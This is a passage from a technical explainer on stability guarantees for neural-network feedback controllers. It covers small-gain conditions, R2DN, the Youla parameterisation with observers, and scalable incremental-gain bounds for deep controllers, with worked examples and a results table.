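The gain from w to v is |bc|/(E − |r|). This is always below 1 because E − |r| ≥ (b² + c²)/2 + ε ≥ |bc| + ε. For larger systems, the paper uses a matrix version of the same construction.

Barbara and colleagues argue that a small-gain condition is not too strict for a flexible model, because training can adjust the units in which the two parts exchange signals. In the earlier loop with two separate unknown components, for example, rescaling one channel by √200 lowers the norm of the linear part from 10 to 0.71. An engineer analysing a fixed loop has to search for such scalings, but R2DN learns both parts together, so its weights can absorb the scalings.

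R2DN trained and ran up to ten times as fast as REN, with similar accuracy, in tests on modelling a nonlinear system, estimating hidden states, feedback control and classifying images that arrive as sequences. It can also include components that have no equilibrium form, such as attention, as long as they are 1-Lipschitz.

### Reacting only to surprises

A stable network can still destabilise a plant. The Youla parameterisation, which Youla and Kučera developed independently in the 1970s for linear systems, avoids this by changing the network's input. An observer, a model running alongside the plant, predicts each measurement. The network receives only the difference between the actual and predicted values, and adds its output to that of an existing stabilising controller.

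Suppose the plant is x⁺ = 2x + u + w, where w is a disturbance, and the existing controller is −1.5x. Let the network add a correction c, so the loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + c + w. If the network's input is x, the gain from c to x is 2, and the small-gain theorem requires a Lipschitz constant below 0.5. If the input is instead the prediction error, it depends only on w, because the observer's prediction accounts for u. The correction then cannot affect the network's input, so the system is a cascade and remains stable with any stable network, however large the network's Lipschitz constant.

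An inaccurate model brings back some feedback, because the prediction error then depends on x. If the true plant is x⁺ = 2.1x + u + w, the prediction error is 0.1x + w, and the gain from the correction to the prediction error is 0.25. To satisfy the small-gain condition, the network's Lipschitz constant must be below 4, which is still ten times the limit of 0.4 for a network that reads x directly.

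For linear plants with an exact model, *React to Surprises* confirms that the parameterisation contains exactly the controllers that make the loop contracting and Lipschitz. This also holds for nonlinear plants if the controller can measure the whole state. With partial measurements and unknown disturbances, the loop around a nonlinear plant can lose these properties. In the paper's counterexample, the plant is x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u + w and the observer is an exact copy without the disturbance. The observer's error then depends on the state, and therefore on the control. With a Lipschitz but steep correction and a constant disturbance of 2, trajectories from two initial conditions never converge. They still stay close together, in a tube, because the observer's error at each step is at most half the previous error plus 2, regardless of the correction. The general theorem guarantees such a tube,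 with a width proportional to the size of the disturbance.

The experiments in *React to Surprises* use a REN as the correction. One uses Doyle's LQG example, where good controllers are very close to unstable ones. The Youla version converged to nearly the optimal cost. RENs that took the measurements directly as input never came close to that cost, and some that seemed stable over the 100 seconds used in training became unstable in longer tests.

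In another experiment, the controller balanced a pole on a cart, with a pole mass anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. Because the model was uncertain, the researchers used the small-gain theorem to limit the REN's Lipschitz constant, and added a filter so that the limit was strict only at frequencies where the model was unreliable. The controller stayed stable over the whole range of masses and performed nearly as well as a time-invariant LQG controller that was given the mass. A standard recurrent network without guarantees became unstable for light poles. Removing the filter, the nonlinearity or the Youla structure worsened performance, and removing the Youla structure worsened it most.

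All the experiments add random Gaussian noise to the observations, so they do not show how the controllers perform under the worst-case errors an adversary might choose. The theorems cover such errors, but mostly guarantee only that some finite bound exists. A loop that amplifies observation errors a thousandfold can still be contracting and Lipschitz. Getting a specific bound requires calculating the loop's incremental gain.

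### Bounds for deep controllers

Wang and colleagues developed a faster way to calculate this gain in September 2026. The most precise method puts a slope constraint on every neuron and combines them with the plant's equations in one semidefinite program, which soon becomes too large. The small-gain test summarises the whole network by its Lipschitz constant instead. Their method uses a summary of intermediate detail, the quadratic inequality

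dᵀY₁d + 2dᵀY₃q + qᵀY₂q ≤ 0,

where d is the change in the network's input and q the change in its output. The choice Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L² and Y₃ = 0 recovers the statement that the Lipschitz constant is at most L. Other choices can treat some input directions differently from others, and Y₃ can record whether the output tends to move with the input or against it.

The algorithm alternates between the network and the plant. It uses a fast Lipschitz method, such as a variant of ECLipsE, for all layers except the last, then adjusts the three matrices to suit the plant. The size of the remaining semidefinite program depends on the plant and the widths of the last two layers, but not on the network's depth. The table below shows the lowest bound on the loop's incremental gain that each approach found on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The synthetic networks have 50 neurons per layer.

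| Loop | All neurons jointly | New method | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state plant, 20 layers | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One-state plant, 100 layers | Out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One-state plant, 5,000 layers | Out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five-state plant, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five-state plant, 5,000 layers | Out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

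In the docking example, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a linear controller, and each thruster's strength is uncertain by 5%. The small-gain bound exceeds the joint bound by 56%, while the new bound exceeds it by only 7%. The results for 5,000 layers are impressive for their scale, but the more precise methods did not finish, so it is hard to tell how close these results are to the true gain.

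A system with a finite incremental gain may never converge to a fixed point. Suppose x⁺ = sx + 1, where s alternates between 0.5 and −0.5. The size of the difference between any two trajectories halves at every step, but they all end up alternating between 1.2 and 0.4. Wang and colleagues prove that their condition allows such behaviour when the unknown component varies with time. If one trajectory converges to a fixed point, all of them do.

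### Plant models, conservatism and size

Most of these methods require a linear model of the plant, with quadratic constraints to cover whatever the model leaves out. Shah and Cortés (2025) observe in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* that this requirement limits the methods' use on real systems. They extend the approach to plant models that contain trained networks and products of the state and the control. Their guarantee is only local, and they tested it in simulation on a system with four states.

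The Youla approach can handle nonlinear plants but needs a good observer, which in practice requires a good model. Controllers that use a camera are especially difficult because the plant then includes image formation. A small turn of a car can change thousands of pixels in a way that no simple linear model describes.

Conservatism also accumulates, because the constraints on the plant allow more behaviour than the real plant can produce, and those on the activations allow more than the network can. Designing the controller and its certificate together reduces this problem, since training can find controllers that are easy to certify, but the rod-and-cart experiment shows that this may lower performance somewhat.

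Network size limits these analyses less than it once did. On the laptop used for the table, the joint analysis handled a network with 60 layers of 50 neurons but ran out of memory at 80 layers. The reduced method works for far deeper networks, but its final semidefinite program still grows with the width of the last two layers and the number of states in the plant.
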